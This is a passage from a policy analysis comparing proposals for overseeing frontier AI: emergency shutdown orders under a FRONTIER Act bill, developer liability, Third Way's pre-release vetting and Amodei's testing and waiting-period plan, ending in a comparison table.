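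1. **Provisional order.** The secretary can act on a preliminary judgment, and the order takes effect at once. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The company has ten days to ask for one. The secretary must then decide within 30 days, show the company the information behind the order and carry the burden of proof.
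3. **Final order.** The secretary must give written reasons and publish the order, with sensitive details removed. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. **Court review.** A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges.

Under this law, officials could still have switched off Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. The shutdown lasted 18 days, so it could have ended before a hearing officer had to rule or a court could examine the evidence. But officials would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for the order and what would end it, and inform Congress within three days. They would also have had to believe that a disaster was imminent, which would have been hard if, as Anthropic says, the jailbreak revealed only a few minor, known software flaws.

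The bill would make this the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid the bill's limits by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

Under this approach, a company may go ahead unless the government shows that it should stop, which makes it different from a licence. An order could keep an open-weight model from being published. If the weights were already public, the order would bind only the developer and people knowingly working with the developer, so others could keep using their copies.

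The bill's coverage is a more serious weakness. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as California, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so as training becomes more efficient, the emergency power would cover fewer of the models it might be needed for.

States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill stops them from imposing their own duties on developers for frontier safety reports, audits and incidents. An earlier version would have limited this ban to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the ban in the July bill has no end date.

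Anthropic's October draft would have let a judge decide whether to block a model. The Commerce Department would have had to make a detailed case in court, and the judge would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the judge would also have had to consider the harm from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, objected that the draft did not mention the harm from failing to block it. A judge is less likely than a commerce secretary to favour the president's friends, but probably knows less about AI and would take longer to act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's ban on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

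### Making developers pay for harm

Liability does not require a threshold or a regulator. If a developer's carelessness contributes to a disaster, the victims can sue. The prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to be careful with every model it makes, including those that legislators did not anticipate.

But a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million plans to release a model with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the start-up can lose only its $50 million, so its expected loss is $50,000. A safety test that costs $1 million and halves that chance would save the public $5 million on average. It would save the start-up only $25,000, so the start-up would do better to skip the test. A company worth $500 billion could lose the full $10 billion, so it would have good reason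 to pay for the test.

Liability works best on the largest developers and worst on small ones that publish weights. Victims would also have to prove that the developer was careless and that its model contributed to the harm. This would be very hard if the attacker had run an altered open-weight model on a private computer, and harder still if the developer was in China. Governments could require insurance, as the United States does for nuclear reactors. But developers could not then release a model that no insurer would cover, so insurers would in effect be licensing models.

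Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, could face such lawsuits, wants both liability and regulation. He says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees on both points.

### Third Way's vetting before release

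Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, wants the government to decide before every frontier release whether it can go ahead. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) objects that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft that preceded it requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before the public gets it. The paper proposes requiring developers to submit every frontier model to an independent evaluation before releasing it in the United States, and barring the release of any model that fails.

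Either CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing group, or licensed private verifiers would decide whether to block a model, using their own tests and, where necessary, classified information. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get a model first. Any block would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

Sexton says the aim is not to give the government a standing veto, because the events of June showed that it already has one. But a rule that forbids release until a model passes a review is a licence, even if its supporters call it something else. If the reviewer also prescribes the tests, the rule is approval regulation. Such a rule would be better than the version officials improvised in 2026, because developers would know about it in advance and the public would see at least some of the reasoning.

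The choice between CAISI and private verifiers is difficult. Sexton acknowledges that a government agency might be slow and that the White House could interfere with it, while private verifiers might approve whatever their customers sent them. If verifiers made the final decision, a president would find it harder to punish a particular company, but the company could use its money to influence the decision more easily.

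CAISI could not do the job at its present size. Its budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners cost $1.9 million, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for about eight such trials a year. More money would not solve the harder problem of deciding what counts as safe. The memo proposes sensible features for a review, such as openness and equal treatment, but gives no test result or level of risk at which a model should fail.

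### Amodei's plan for testing and waiting

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. They go further than Third Way's proposal because they cover unreleased models. Amodei wants a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee.

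Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test each model for biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of human control and other national security risks. The government could then block a release, internal use or even a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This is a big change from Anthropic's October draft, in which only a court could block a model. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, which is understandable after what happened to Fable 5.

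Amodei also wants a limit on how quickly the whole industry advances. In September he suggested either capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei now prefers the threshold because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh describes this limit and the testing rule together as close to a "license to train".

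That description is fair. A company that had to wait for the test results would need a licence in the ordinary sense, whereas letting it go ahead until officials objected would give the government only a veto. In practice the difference might be small, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run that officials could stop halfway. The plan would also have the main problem of any development licence, which is that at the start of training the government would have only forecasts of what the model could do.

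**The waiting period.** Amodei's most original idea is to require a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait before using it to improve future ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

A fixed wait differs from a licence because it ends on a set date without anyone's approval. It gives officials little discretion, although someone has to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Compliance would be harder to check because the use happens inside the company, and checking would probably depend on the embedded evaluators.

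However, the wait may not achieve much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds it to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two whose benefits Amodei had written about in September. The effect is small because researchers carry on with their best earlier AI model, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on one speculative forecasting model, but the reason behind it is convincing. The wait would also do nothing to stop criminals from misusing an AI model already on sale.

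A delay can be useful if a company has work to do in the meantime. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says this gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is also an argument for a law, since a company that waits alone gives up part of its lead.

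Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. An essay OpenAI's leaders published the same day also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that it gave the government no role in enforcing them.

### The options side by side

The table compares how the options would work if a government carried them out competently. "Skilled users" are people who already have the expertise for an attack, and "discretion" means how much depends on somebody's judgment in each case. The rules that act earliest tend to involve the most discretion, because officials have to judge a danger that has not yet appeared. DNA screening is the main exception, since a supplier can check an order against a list.

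| Option | Does it act before harm? | Does it reach open weights? | Does it reach skilled users? | How much depends on a correct threshold? | How much discretion does it give? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified access | Yes | No | Partly; insiders pass the checks | Some; someone must list the restricted abilities | A lot, mostly to companies |
| DNA screening | Yes | Yes, for biology only | Partly; some can avoid suppliers | Some; the list of sequences must be right | Little |
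| Rules on uses | Rarely, against deliberate attacks | Yes, if police can find the user | Yes, if police can find them | Very little | Little; courts decide |
| State disclosure laws | Only if the company acts on its own findings | Only through the developer, before publication | No | A lot | Little to officials, a lot to companies |
| EU AI Act | Partly; testing comes first but officials usually act later | Partly; nobody can recall the copies | Only through the model's safeguards | Some; officials can add smaller models | A moderate amount |
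| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if a verifier or official notices the danger in time | Only before publication | Only through the model's safeguards | A lot; officials cannot lower the threshold | A moderate amount, with a hearing and time limits |
| Liability | Only by giving developers a reason to be careful | Weakly | Hardly; they may have nothing to pay with | None | Little to officials; courts decide |
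| Third Way's vetting | Yes | Only before publication, and only if the developer obeys American law | Only if the reviewer blocks or restricts the model | A lot | A lot |
| Amodei's testing and power to block | Yes, from the start of training | Only before publication, and only if the developer obeys American law | Only if the government blocks or restricts the model | A lot | A lot |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | Yes, but only against runaway self-improvement | No | No | Some; someone must decide which models count | Little |
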